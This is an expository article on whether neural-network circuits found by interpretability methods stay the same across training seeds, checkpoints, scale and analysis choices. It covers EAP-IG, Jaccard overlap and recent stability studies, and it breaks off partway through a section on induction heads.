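# Stability of neural network circuits across random seeds, training checkpoints and model scale

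## Circuits, training runs and what counts as the same circuit

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does by the computations inside it. Their typical result is a circuit, a small part of the network that they claim carries out one particular behaviour, such as continuing a repeated phrase or adding two numbers. Most circuit analyses look at a single network, often at a single moment in its training. If its developers had started from different random numbers, stopped training earlier or built a larger network, the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would be different, and nobody could say in advance whether the circuit would still be there. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how models develop during training, gives the example of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. When researchers find a circuit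 in it, they typically do not know whether the next larger GPT-2 has the same circuit, or whether another random start would have produced it.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position, called the residual stream. This vector starts as the one assigned to that token in the vocabulary, and each layer then adds to it in turn.

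Each layer contains several attention heads and an MLP. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. For a position i and each position j up to and including i, the head computes a score for how relevant j is to i, and it turns these scores into weights a(i,j), which are positive and sum to 1. Its output at position i is

o(i) = Σⱼ a(i,j) · W · x(j)

where x(j) is the residual stream at position j and W is a matrix that the head acquired in training. The weights settle where the information comes from, and W settles what the head copies and in what form. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each token position separately and cannot move anything between positions. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream at the final position into logits, the scores for every possible next token, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

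Researchers write an attention head as (layer, head), usually counting from zero, so (4,6) is the seventh head of the fifth layer. GPT-2 Small has twelve layers of twelve heads, 144 in all.

### Finding and testing a circuit

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about image-recognition networks, defined a circuit as a computational subgraph of a network, made up of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. It defined a feature as a direction in the space of neuron activations, which at best corresponds to something a person can name. Its leading example was a family of neurons that each respond to curves of a different orientation. The network builds these curve detectors from simpler line and curve detectors in the previous layer, and Olah and his co-authors could work out how from the weights. Researchers studying language models more often work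 with coarser parts, such as whole attention heads and whole MLPs, and test which of them a behaviour depends on.

The correct continuation of the prompt "When Alice and Ben left the station, Ben handed the ticket to" is "Alice". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, after the grammatical role of the missing name, and they measure performance by the logit of "Alice" minus the logit of "Ben". Suppose this difference is 3 for some model (the numbers in this example are invented).

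Ablation removes or overwrites a component's output, for instance with zeros or with its average over many prompts. If overwriting head (4,6) reduces the difference from 3 to 0.5, the model relies on that head here. The method is imprecise because the overwritten output may also have carried information that has little to do with which name is right.

Patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt, "When Alice and Ben left the station, Alice handed the ticket to", where the right answer is "Ben" and the difference is −3. She stores the output of head (4,6) from that run and pastes it into the run on the first prompt. Since the prompts differ only in which name is repeated, any shift towards "Ben" must come from information about the repeated name that passes through this head.

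Neither test on a single head shows that a whole proposed circuit is enough for the task. To test that, the researcher keeps the circuit's components at their values from the first prompt and overwrites everything else with values from the second. If the difference is then 2.4, compared with −3 under full corruption and 3 in the intact model, the circuit has recovered 5.4 of 6 points, a faithfulness of 0.9. A faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size, because the complete model trivially scores 1. A careful study also tests the parts outside the circuit. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) removed the parts of a small network that they had identified as important in their explanation, which destroyed its performance. When they removed the parts they took for noise, the network did as well as before and often better.

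He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, combine size and success in one number. They patch a set of heads at once with outputs from a donor prompt and count how often the model gives the donor prompt's answer. They define circuit size as the number of heads in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a chosen threshold.

### What differs between one model and the next

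A training run is one complete training of a network. It starts from random weights and adjusts them over many steps, each using a small batch of text. A single number, the training seed, determines the initial weights and usually the order of the data. Repeating the run with the same architecture, data and settings but a different training seed produces a retrained copy. Developers save the weights at intervals during a run, and each saved version is a checkpoint. They can also change the network's scale, which is its number of parameters. Models that share an architecture and a training recipe but differ in seed, checkpoint or scale form a model family.

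"Seed" can also mean an analysis seed, which fixes the random choices that many analyses of a finished model involve, such as which prompts to sample. Varying the analysis seed shows how repeatable the analysis is, without changing the model's weights.

There is direct evidence that these variations can alter a circuit with little change in performance. He and colleagues took GPT-2 Small and five models of the same architecture that share one training recipe and differ only in training seed. On 2,048 pairs of indirect-object prompts, they tried all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads. The six models get between 98.9 and 99.8 per cent of the prompts right. GPT-2 Small needs three heads to carry the answer, and each of the other five needs two. The extra head may be partly due to GPT-2 Small's training recipe, which the other five do not share. But at a stricter threshold, a success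 rate of 0.95, the number also varies between models that differ only in seed, with some needing two heads and some three. In one language model, the number at that threshold went from two to three and back to two over the second half of training.

The difference between two heads and three is small, and may be even smaller than it looks, because circuit size depends on a cut-off. If the success rate of the best pair of heads slips from 0.951 to 0.949, the count goes up by one even though the model has barely changed, a point He and colleagues make themselves. They found a wider spread in 30 small recurrent networks (an older design, which reads a sequence one element at a time) that had learned to track whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were perfectly accurate, but at a cut-off of 0.9, ten of them needed two hidden units, nineteen needed three and one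 needed four.

Two models that need the same number of heads may still use heads with different indices. The heads in a layer all read the same residual stream, and the layer adds up their outputs, so their order doesn't matter. Swapping all the weights of heads 3 and 7 in a layer leaves every prediction unchanged. In GPT-2 Small, the twelve heads of a single layer can be arranged in 12! orders, about 479 million, without affecting the model's behaviour. Random initialisation gives no index an advantage either, because it draws the weights for every head from the same distribution. Trott (2025) observes in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that there is no intrinsic reason for a given head index to have the same function in two models, even with the same architecture and data.

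The finding "head (4,6) does X" therefore cannot be expected to hold in a retrained copy. If exactly one head in layer 4 of the copy does X, and the layer has twelve heads, the chance that it is head 6 is one in twelve. The layer number is less arbitrary, because layer 5 takes layer 4's output as input and never the reverse. Within one training run, the whole label keeps its meaning, because head (4,6) at step 100,000 is the same head as at step 50,000, with further weight updates. Fine-tuning, which continues training on new data, also preserves the labels. Models of different sizes often have no corresponding slots to compare, because the larger model has more layers or more heads per layer.

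Similarly, if every component that reads from or writes to the residual stream rotated its axes in the same way, the computation would stay the same, or very nearly so, depending on details of the architecture. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) therefore proposes that two seeds have learned the same features if some rotation aligns the feature directions of one model with those of the other, and that comparing the models without that rotation will show disagreement. It makes the testable prediction that, once researchers apply the right rotation, tools that work on a model's activations should transfer between seeds better than tools that work on its weights and components.

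### The universality hypothesis

*Zoom In* made three claims about neural networks. The third, now known as the universality hypothesis, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues labelled all three claims speculative. They modelled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, and pointed out that Schwann's third claim was badly wrong. Their evidence came from vision, where they had found curve detectors in every non-trivial model they examined carefully.

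Universality mattered to them for practical reasons. In a passage that Trott quotes, they write that if it held in its strongest form, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features", which researchers would compile once and then use to recognise features in other models. If it were mostly false, they thought it would make sense to study a handful of models of particular importance to society and hope that those models stop changing every year. They also allowed for intermediate cases, in which some lessons transfer and others have to be learned afresh. Chughtai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about research on small models. If universality holds, what researchers learn from a toy network will help them with the systems that people use. If it doesn't, small models may still teach some general principles, but effort should go into automated methods that work directly on large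 models.

"Analogous" is imprecise, and Chughtai and colleagues split the hypothesis into a strong and a weak form. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that there are underlying principles to understand, but that each model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They trained networks to multiply elements of mathematical groups and considered the results compelling evidence for the weak form and against the strong one.

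The strong form is hard to defend if "the same circuit" means the same head indices, because those depend on an arbitrary labelling. It needs a looser definition, under which two circuits are the same if some relabelling turns one into the other. The weak form is too easy to satisfy, because any two models that solve a task have something in common under a vague enough description, if only that both solve it. Weak universality therefore has content only when its defender writes down the shared principle beforehand and says what would violate it. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) regards the choice between the two forms as unresolved because researchers have yet to measure systematically how similar the parts of different models are. It also gives an example where the answer matters outside computer science. Suppose that researchers train a language model on data about a disease,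 find a circuit in it and interpret the circuit as an account of the disease. If models trained from other random seeds do not have the circuit, its structure may reflect the accidents of one training run and reveal little about the disease.

### Five ways in which two circuits can correspond

Comparing circuits across models therefore requires a better basis than head indices. Trott looks to neurophysiology, where researchers make general claims about cell types by comparing gene expression, function, activity over time and anatomical connections, even though no two brains match cell for cell. He proposes five axes on which circuits in two models might correspond and describes the kind of claim each would support.

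| Axis | What the comparison looks at | Sample claim, after Trott |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What the component does, wherever it sits | All of the models studied have heads that perform function X |
| Position | The layer, as a number or as a fraction of the model's depth | Heads that perform X sit halfway up in every model |
| Development | When in training the component appears | Heads that perform X appear after 2 billion tokens of training in every model |
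| Relations | How the component connects with others | Heads that perform X sit in the layer directly after heads that perform Y |
| Configuration | Where the component lies in the space of weights or activations | Heads that perform X always occupy the same region of weight space |

A circuit can be consistent across training runs on one axis but not on another. In Trott's own experiment on heads that attend to the previous token, retrained copies of a model agreed closely on when in training such heads appear, but much less on where in the network. A report that a circuit "replicates" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the axis.

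Trott concedes that function is probably the only one of the five axes strictly necessary for saying that two circuits implement the same function. He considers the objection that it is also sufficient, which would make the other four superfluous. He replies that the other axes organise the differences that remain. If two models both have heads for X but one acquires them much later, that is worth knowing, particularly if the delay is associated with something else, such as model size. Agreement on further axes also makes it more plausible that the two circuits are the same, rather than different mechanisms that happen to pass the same test. This last argument has some force, because functional definitions are often loose. A head can attend to the right tokens without passing on anything that the rest of the model uses.

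A more radical objection is that researchers do not need to compare circuits across models at all. Psychologists distinguish nomothetic research, which looks for general laws, from idiographic research, which describes individual cases. If interpretability is idiographic, a correct map of the circuit in one model is enough. Trott accepts that this would follow but disputes that interpretability is idiographic. He replies that the field's founding texts name universal circuits as a high-level goal, and that universality or something near it would make the work far more tractable. This reply describes what researchers have wanted but does not show that they should want it. A company that has to know whether its one deployed model hides a dangerous mechanism has an idiographic question, and a good map of that model would answer it. The objection no longer applies when the company updates the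 model, or when a textbook states the finding as a fact about language models in general.

Trott argues that even if software could map the circuits in any new model within hours, so that nobody had to extrapolate from old ones, researchers would still need a vocabulary for saying which maps resemble each other and in what respect. He also acknowledges practical obstacles. Developers of most models release neither retrained copies nor checkpoints, and existing models are not a representative sample of possible models, since commercial and research interests determined which ones were built. Much of the work on stability therefore relies on a few open collections. The most important is Pythia, a suite of language models in several sizes with public checkpoints. Nine seeds are available at each of four sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters.

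### Invariance and stability

Part of the dispute over individual models and general laws has a longer history in the philosophy of science. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) argues that a generalization must be invariant to explain anything. A generalization that relates X to Y is invariant if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on the variables that figure in it. An intervention on X is a change that can affect Y only through X and is not correlated with other causes of Y.

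The definition excludes correlations that break down under intervention, such as the one between a barometer's reading and a storm. Air pressure causes both, so a falling needle is a good sign of a storm. But if someone fixed the needle at a randomly chosen reading, the weather would not change. The reading would no longer predict storms, so it does not explain them.

Woodward distinguishes such interventions from changes in background conditions, which are things the generalization does not mention. The law of gravitation, for example, relates force to masses and distance, and it still holds if somebody paints the masses another colour. But even a generalization that explains nothing can be robust in this way. Woodward's example is the statement that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day in January 1999 are dimes. It would have remained true if Mars had been in a different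 position or if other people had led China, but it doesn't explain why a coin is a dime, and a penny slipped into the pocket remains a penny.

The reverse case, in which a relation holds narrowly but still explains, matters more for circuits. Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, considers a spring that obeys F = −kX, where X is how far it is stretched, F is the force with which it pulls back and k is a constant for springs of that sort. The relation fails if somebody stretches the spring too far or heats it too much, and many other springs do not obey it. Within its range it still explains why this spring pulls as hard as it does, though Woodward agrees that the explanation is shallow. He argues that explanation depends on what would happen to the object under study if somebody intervened on it, not on how other objects behave. He applies the point to biology: a generalization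 about how a particular neural circuit responds to stimulation can be causal and explanatory even if few other organisms have that circuit. Conversely, a regularity can hold nearly everywhere and explain nothing. Every region of space has background radiation of about 2.7 kelvin, but changing it in one region would not change it in the next.

Woodward still treats robustness to circumstances as important. His *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006) calls a causal claim sensitive if it holds in the actual circumstances but would fail in somewhat different ones. When Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, the claim that her throw broke it is insensitive, because the bottle would also have shattered a minute later or ten feet to the right. But suppose Billy has promised to throw a rock if Suzy scratches her nose. Her scratching then causes the bottle to break in some sense, but the claim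 is sensitive because it depends on an elaborate setup. Woodward connects insensitivity with the expectation that causal knowledge should generalize, or be "exportable."

None of these texts deals with artificial networks, so applying them requires deciding what counts as a variable and what counts as background. In the claim "overwriting the output of head (4,6) lowers the logit difference", the variables are the head's output and the logit difference, and ablation and patching are interventions on the head's output. The training seed, the checkpoint and the scale of the model do not appear in the claim, so they belong to the background. Ablating the head in one model then tests whether the claim is invariant, and repeating the ablation in retrained copies, at other checkpoints or at other sizes tests whether it is stable.

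On this reading, if the interventions were sound, a circuit explains the behaviour of the model in which researchers found it, even if it does not recur in a retrained copy. In audits by He and colleagues, near-certainty about individual models went together with differences between them. The audits certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits and a refusal mechanism in seven language models, each by live interventions on the model concerned. Two of the models recalled facts with perfect accuracy, but one had a circuit of exactly two heads and the other a circuit of exactly three.

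Recurrence does not prove a causal role. If every retrained copy has a head that attends from the second "Ben" to the first, the pattern is highly stable, but the head might only correlate with the model's output while other components produce it. Settling this requires intervening on the head, and doing so in more than one copy if the conclusion is to cover the whole family.

A claim about a circuit can be stable across the later checkpoints of one run but fail across seeds, so "the circuit is stable" is incomplete without the condition that was varied and the range it was varied over. Stability also depends on how the claim is worded. "Head (4,6) copies the name" will fail in most retrained copies because head labels don't correspond across runs, whereas "some head in the middle layers copies the name" may hold in all of them.

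Woodward's scheme does not fit perfectly here. A retrained copy is, strictly speaking, a different object, more like a second spring than the first spring on a warmer day, while a later checkpoint is closer to the same object under changed conditions. Also, scale is sometimes a variable in the generalization rather than a background condition, as in the claim that larger models form a circuit earlier. Training models of several sizes is then the intervention that tests the claim.

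### Measuring overlap

When researchers want a single number for how much two circuits agree, they often use the Jaccard similarity, also called intersection over union. For two sets of components A and B it is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of components that the circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. It runs from 0, for nothing in common, to 1, for identical sets. In small circuits it falls quickly: two circuits of three heads that share two of them score 2/4, or 0.5. Two circuits of twenty heads that share nineteen score 19/21, about 0.90. If somebody picks two sets of three heads at random from the 144 in GPT-2 Small, the expected score is about 0.013.

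Suppose two retrained copies, model A and model B, both complete the sentence about Alice and Ben using the same three-step method. The heads in this example are invented.

| Step | Head in model A | Head in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the name that occurs twice | (1,3) | (1,9) |
| Steer the last position away from the marked name | (3,0) | (3,5) |
| Copy the remaining name to the output | (4,6) | (4,2) |

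The two circuits have six heads between them and share none, so their Jaccard similarity is 0/6 = 0. But they implement the same algorithm. Each step uses the same information and produces the same result in both models, and ablating the head for a given step impairs both models equally. Renaming model B's heads within their layers to match model A's raises the similarity to 1 without changing any of model B's predictions.

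The measure can also overstate similarity. A hypothetical model C could use the same heads as model A, (1,3), (3,0) and (4,6), but mark the name that occurs only once and steer the last position towards it. Models A and C would then have a Jaccard similarity of 1 despite using different algorithms.

The overlap score is informative where labels have a fixed meaning, as they do between two analyses of one finished model or two checkpoints of one run. *Certified Circuits* (2026) makes the first kind of comparison and reports a mean score of 0.973 between circuits found with 40 different analysis seeds, across 100 image classes. This is strong evidence that the method gives repeatable results, but it doesn't show whether retrained copies would have the same circuits. Across training seeds, a low score could mean a different algorithm or only different labels, so researchers have to match heads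 by what they do before measuring overlap.

Someone free to pair any head with any other can make almost any two circuits of equal size look alike, so the pairing needs a criterion that does not depend on the heads' labels. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compares heads by their attention scores, a table of how strongly each token in a text attends to each other token. The table's rows and columns are token positions, which are the same for every model that splits the text in the same way, so neither the order of the heads nor the orientation of the residual stream affects the comparison. The table does not show what a head copies from the tokens it attends to, so two heads with matching tables may still write different things into the residual stream.

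## How much two analyses of one model differ

If a researcher finds different circuits in two retrained copies of a model, training may have produced different mechanisms, or the circuit-finding method may give different results on each run. Repeating the analysis on one trained model separates these explanations, because any disagreement then comes from the analysis. Several papers from 2026 report such tests, and any "seed" they vary is the analysis seed, not the training seed.

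### How EAP-IG finds a circuit

Much of this work uses edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. The method treats a model as a set of components joined by edges, where each edge carries the output of one component to an input of a later one. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges under the usual convention, which counts three inputs for each attention head. Two of these inputs determine where the head attends, and the third determines what it copies.

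The aim is to score every edge by what happens when the researcher patches it. Let x be the prompt in which Ben hands over the ticket, x′ the one in which Alice does, and L the logit difference. The exact score of an edge e is

S(e) = L(x, with e carrying its value from x′) − L(x)

Computing this directly takes a separate run of the model for each edge on each prompt, which is more than three million runs for 100 prompts.

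Edge attribution patching (EAP), the simpler parent method, estimates the scores instead. The researcher runs the model once on each prompt, stores the output of every component, and computes the gradient of L, which is the rate at which L changes as each component's input changes slightly. The estimate is

S(e) ≈ (z′ − z) · g

where z and z′ are the sending component's outputs on x and x′, and g is the gradient at the receiving component's input. This assumes that the slope at x stays the same all the way to x′.

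Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of a patch from the slope at a single point, and this estimate is often wrong. In an invented example, a metric L rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. The activation is 3 on prompt x and 0 on prompt x′, so patching in the x′ value lowers L by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. Of six evenly spaced points (0.25, 0.75 and so on up to 2.75), two lie on the rising part, so the average slope is 1/3. The estimate is then (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1, which matches the actual change. In the most common version of EAP-IG, the points in between are blends of the two prompts' input vectors. Activations deeper in the network may not change linearly as the inputs do, so the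 scores are still approximate.

The researcher then averages each edge's score over all prompt pairs, ranks the edges and chooses how many of the top ones to keep.

### Resampling the prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat the circuit an analysis finds as a statistical estimate and measure how much it varies with the sample. They used GPT-2 Small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and completing a span of years with a year later than the first.

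Their main test was the bootstrap. They sampled prompts from the original set with replacement, so some prompts were repeated and others left out. They made 100 such sets, ran the whole procedure on each, and averaged the Jaccard similarity of the edges over all pairs of circuits.

| Task | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
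| Subject and verb | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Later year | not listed | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The overall mean is 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that score share about 72 per cent of their edges, while two with a score of 0.33 share about half. Only one of the eight combinations reaches 0.8, which Méloux and his co-authors tentatively propose as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Circuits from freshly generated prompts agreed better than those from the bootstrap, with a mean of 0.790, and circuits from paraphrased prompts reached 0.799. This is odd, because new prompts should change the result at least as much as resampling the old ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges. But the bootstrap circuits also matched the full model less well, disagreeing with it on 44 per cent of prompts, compared with 30 per cent for the fresh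 prompts and 15 per cent for the paraphrases, so the conditions probably differ in more than the choice of prompts.

Some of the variation exists even without approximation. When the team computed exact scores for the edges of GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, because the model relies on a given edge more for some prompts than for others. With EAP, which approximates these scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Edges are then kept or dropped according to a cut-off, so a small shift in an edge's average score can change whether it is included in the circuit.

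These figures describe single prompts, and averaging reduces the noise. If an edge's standard deviation equals its mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10 per cent of the mean. That is precise enough to identify a strong edge but not to rank two edges with nearly equal scores near the cut-off. The team 's results for the later-year task in GPT-2 Small are consistent with this. They varied many settings at once to produce 330 circuits, in which only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared. The most frequent edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, was in 91.5 per cent of the circuits, while about half of the 464 were in fewer than a tenth. A similarity score that counts all edges equally hides the core of edges that recur in most circuits.

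The analysis settings, as well as the prompts, affected which circuit was found. For the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, six of seven configurations produced circuits that disagreed with the model on 19 or 20 per cent of prompts, yet one of these six had an overlap of only 0.086 with the median circuit. The results for indirect objects are harder to interpret because those circuits, which had 3 to 12 edges, disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. Low overlap between circuits that mostly fail to match the model is weak evidence about how the model works.

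Méloux and colleagues do not conclude that the models lack a unique circuit. One would expect this kind of instability if several circuits fit equally well, but small samples and approximation errors can also cause it.

### The overlap that chance produces

An overlap score needs a baseline. If two analyses each pick k components at random from N, they share k²/N on average, and their Jaccard similarity is approximately

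J ≈ k / (2N − k)

GPT-2 Small has 156 components, counting its attention heads and 12 MLPs. Two random sets of 20 share about 2.6 components on average (400/156) and together contain about 37.4 different ones, which gives a similarity of about 0.07. This chance level rises with circuit size, reaching about 0.33 for two random halves of the model (78 components each). It is much lower for edges, at about 0.003 for two random sets of 200 out of 32,491. A similarity of 0.14 would therefore be twice the chance level for sets of 20 components and about 45 times the chance level for sets of 200 edges.

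Two circuits can easily overlap more than random sets of components do, because some components are active in many tasks. Merullo and colleagues found that the circuits for two different tasks in GPT-2 Medium share about 78 per cent of their attention heads. Comparing a circuit with those for other tasks in the same model is therefore a stricter test than comparing it with random sets.

### Varying the analyst's choices

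Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects and varied seven choices an analyst has to make. These were the objective used to score edges, the kind of ablation, the source of the corrupted prompts, the metric, the threshold that sets circuit size, the wording of the prompts and the seed used to sample them. Every option came from published work. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit under a preregistered rule. Across pairs of these circuits, the Jaccard similarity between their edges had a mean of 0.14 and a median of 0.04.

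Mahale asks whether circuits could serve as technical documentation under the EU's AI Act, so a fixed program turns each circuit into a short statement. In the version used for the main results, the statement gives the part of the model that dominates (early, middle or late layers) and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale measures instability mainly by the flip rate, the probability that two different analyses lead to different statements, rather than by edge overlap. Over all pairs, the flip rate was 0.73. The most common statement (41 per cent) was that early layers dominate and the circuit is distributed, and the next most common (28 per cent) was that late layers dominate and the circuit is sparse.

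Much of that disagreement reflects circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 0.2746. Mahale also ran random sets of edges of the same sizes through the same program. Their flip rate was 0.4230, so the discovered circuits do contain information about the model.

Both figures are averages over a very uneven mix of circuit sizes. About nine-tenths of the equal-size pairs compare circuits of either 10 or 10,000 edges. At 10 edges, the discovered circuits flip on 45 per cent of pairs and the random ones on 73 per cent. At 10,000 edges, neither group flips, since every circuit yields the same statement. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, random circuits flip less often than discovered ones, because random sets of that size touch nearly every component and so produce almost identical statements. Discovered circuits flip clearly less often than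 random ones only at sizes up to 200 edges.

Mahale also measured functional disagreement. Two circuits agree on a prompt if both answer it correctly or both get it wrong. They agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, a functional disagreement of 0.3972. Since two circuits that are usually right will agree often by luck, Mahale also calculated Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected if the circuits made their errors independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. The result was 0.0146: knowing which prompts one circuit gets wrong says almost nothing about which prompts another gets wrong.

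Mahale explicitly does not claim that discovered circuits are no better than random, or that the analyses find one mechanism and describe it in different words. Mahale also does not attribute the differences between analyses to random seeds. Fixing the seed lowers the overall flip rate by only 0.0009, while fixing the metric lowers it by 0.1377. The paper makes no claim about larger models, and a planned replication on Pythia-160m had not been run when the paper appeared in August 2026.

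### Changing the data used for extraction

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, June 2026) reaches a different view of function. The researchers studied five Pythia models on a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and should then produce the target. The researchers drew the words from four bands by frequency in Pythia's training data, and added a mixed control. For each of the five conditions, they extracted three circuits, using fresh words each time. They mainly used ACDC, an automated method that removes an edge whenever doing so changes the output by less than a threshold.

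The last column of the table applies the chance formula to the average share of edges that the circuits kept.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.01 |

Changing the band lowered the overlap in every model by 0.013 to 0.032, and the confidence intervals exclude zero. This drop is far smaller than the disagreement between repeated extractions from a single band. Someone who extracted one circuit from rare words and one from common words in Pythia-1.4b would have found an overlap of about 0.37 and might have concluded that the model copies the two kinds of word by different mechanisms.

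Functional tests gave little support for that conclusion. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the accuracy gap between the edges common to all five and the full circuit. Edges found in only one band improved accuracy on the other bands almost as much as on their own. To check that their tests can detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task that requires two separate mechanisms, and the same procedure distinguished the two mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the discovery method samples from a group of interchangeable circuits.

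The circuits for rarer and more common words are not quite interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the rarer words reached 92 per cent accuracy on the more common words, but circuits from the more common words reached only 72 per cent on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words keep more edges.

Mahale regards this result as the strongest objection to *Explanation Multiplicity* and answers it with the low kappa. The two sets of data conflict less than the conclusions do. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 per cent of prompts. Their average accuracies on their own bands ranged from 0.88 to 0.96, and two circuits that accurate would agree on about 79 to 92 per cent of prompts even if their errors were independent. High raw agreement is therefore no evidence of a shared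 mechanism here. The errors of a pruned circuit may also depend on which minor edges the method happened to cut, so a low kappa is not good evidence of separate mechanisms. The stronger evidence in the Pythia study comes from transfer between bands and from patching. When the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from a prompt in another band, the four larger models gave that prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time.

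### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* addresses the instability by leaving out components when the data do not clearly show whether they belong in the circuit. The procedure takes a set of examples, deletes each one with a fixed probability, and runs an ordinary discovery method on the rest. It does this 1,000 times and counts how often each component is selected. A component enters the certified circuit only if a statistical test shows that its probability of being selected exceeds a threshold τ. If the test shows that its probability of being excluded exceeds τ, the component is certified as outside the circuit. Otherwise the procedure abstains, and the component is left out.

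A theorem turns these counts into a guarantee. With high confidence, the certified decisions stay the same under any r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the set of examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and p is the probability of deleting an example. For image classifiers the paper uses p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1, a guarantee against one changed image. A larger p gives a larger r but leaves fewer examples for each run.

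This procedure gave a mean overlap of 0.973 over 40 analysis seeds. Even for the ten least stable of the 100 image classes, every pair of runs overlapped by more than 0.95. The test is fairly easy, because the seeds change only which images the procedure deletes, and each run averages over 1,000 deletions. An ordinary method that ranks components by their scores on a fixed set of images has no such randomness, so the test measures noise that certification introduces. In the harder test of rediscovering circuits on different image collections, the certified circuits generally overlapped more than the ordinary ones, although both varied widely on one of the four collections.

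The paper also applies the procedure to EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small. On held-out prompts of the same kind, the certified circuits matched the best accuracy of the ordinary ones with 38 to 75 per cent fewer edges. The paper reports no test across seeds for language models. The guarantee covers changes to the examples but not to the metric or the kind of ablation, which mattered more than the seed in Mahale's study.

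### What a comparison between two models must report

Suppose that two retrained copies, A and B, have circuits with a Jaccard similarity of 0.54 after somebody has matched their heads. Whether that is low depends on how well repeated analyses of each copy agree. The relevant quantity is

gap = ½ (J(A, A) + J(B, B)) − J(A, B)

where J(A, A) is the average overlap between repeated analyses of A, J(B, B) is the same for B, and J(A, B) is the average overlap between analyses of different copies. If repeated analyses of each copy score 0.56, the gap is 0.02, and nearly all of the apparent difference between the copies is noise. If they score 0.95, the gap is 0.41 and needs another explanation. The report should give all three overlaps with confidence intervals, and resample the prompts each time.

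Comparing two copies requires using the same method, metric, ablation and prompts for both. It also requires reporting the circuits' sizes and the overlap expected by chance, particularly for models of different scale. In the Pythia study, repeated extractions agreed much less in the largest model than in the smallest, so a fixed threshold such as 0.8 would make larger models look less consistent regardless of the effect of training.

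Comparing two copies requires matching their heads, which adds error that is absent when comparing two analyses of one model. A fair test would scramble the head labels in one analysis of A, run the same matching procedure, and measure how much of the original overlap it recovers.

The report should also include each circuit's faithfulness and the rule for which parts of the model stay intact during the test. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge of a selected component, instead of only the selected edges, raised the accuracy of one set of edges in Pythia-1.4b by 85 percentage points. Even if both circuits are faithful and the gap is large, a functional test is still needed to show that the difference matters. The researcher can transfer B's matched circuit to A and check whether it works there as well as A's own.

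Two copies of a model trained from different seeds give only one comparison between training runs. Resampling the prompts a hundred times makes the description of those two copies more precise, but estimating how much circuits vary with the training seed requires more retrained copies.

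## Induction heads and previous-token heads

Trott considers induction heads particularly promising candidates for a component that generalises across models. An induction head continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. It usually relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and the two form an induction circuit. Researchers have looked for induction heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters and for previous-token heads in retrained copies of Pythia.

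### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

When a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, the induction circuit raises the logit of B. In the text "Vera Holt met Sam. Vera", for example, A is "Vera" and B is "Holt" if each word and the full stop count as one token.

An attention head's relevance score for positions i and j comes from comparing two vectors, a query from i and a key from j:

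s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j), with q(i) = Q · x(i) and k(j) = K · x(j)

As before, x is the residual stream, and Q and K are two more of the head's trained matrices. The score is high when the query and key point in similar directions.

The previous-token head acts first. At every position it attends to the position just before and writes that token's identity into the residual stream.

| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Matches the query "Vera"? |
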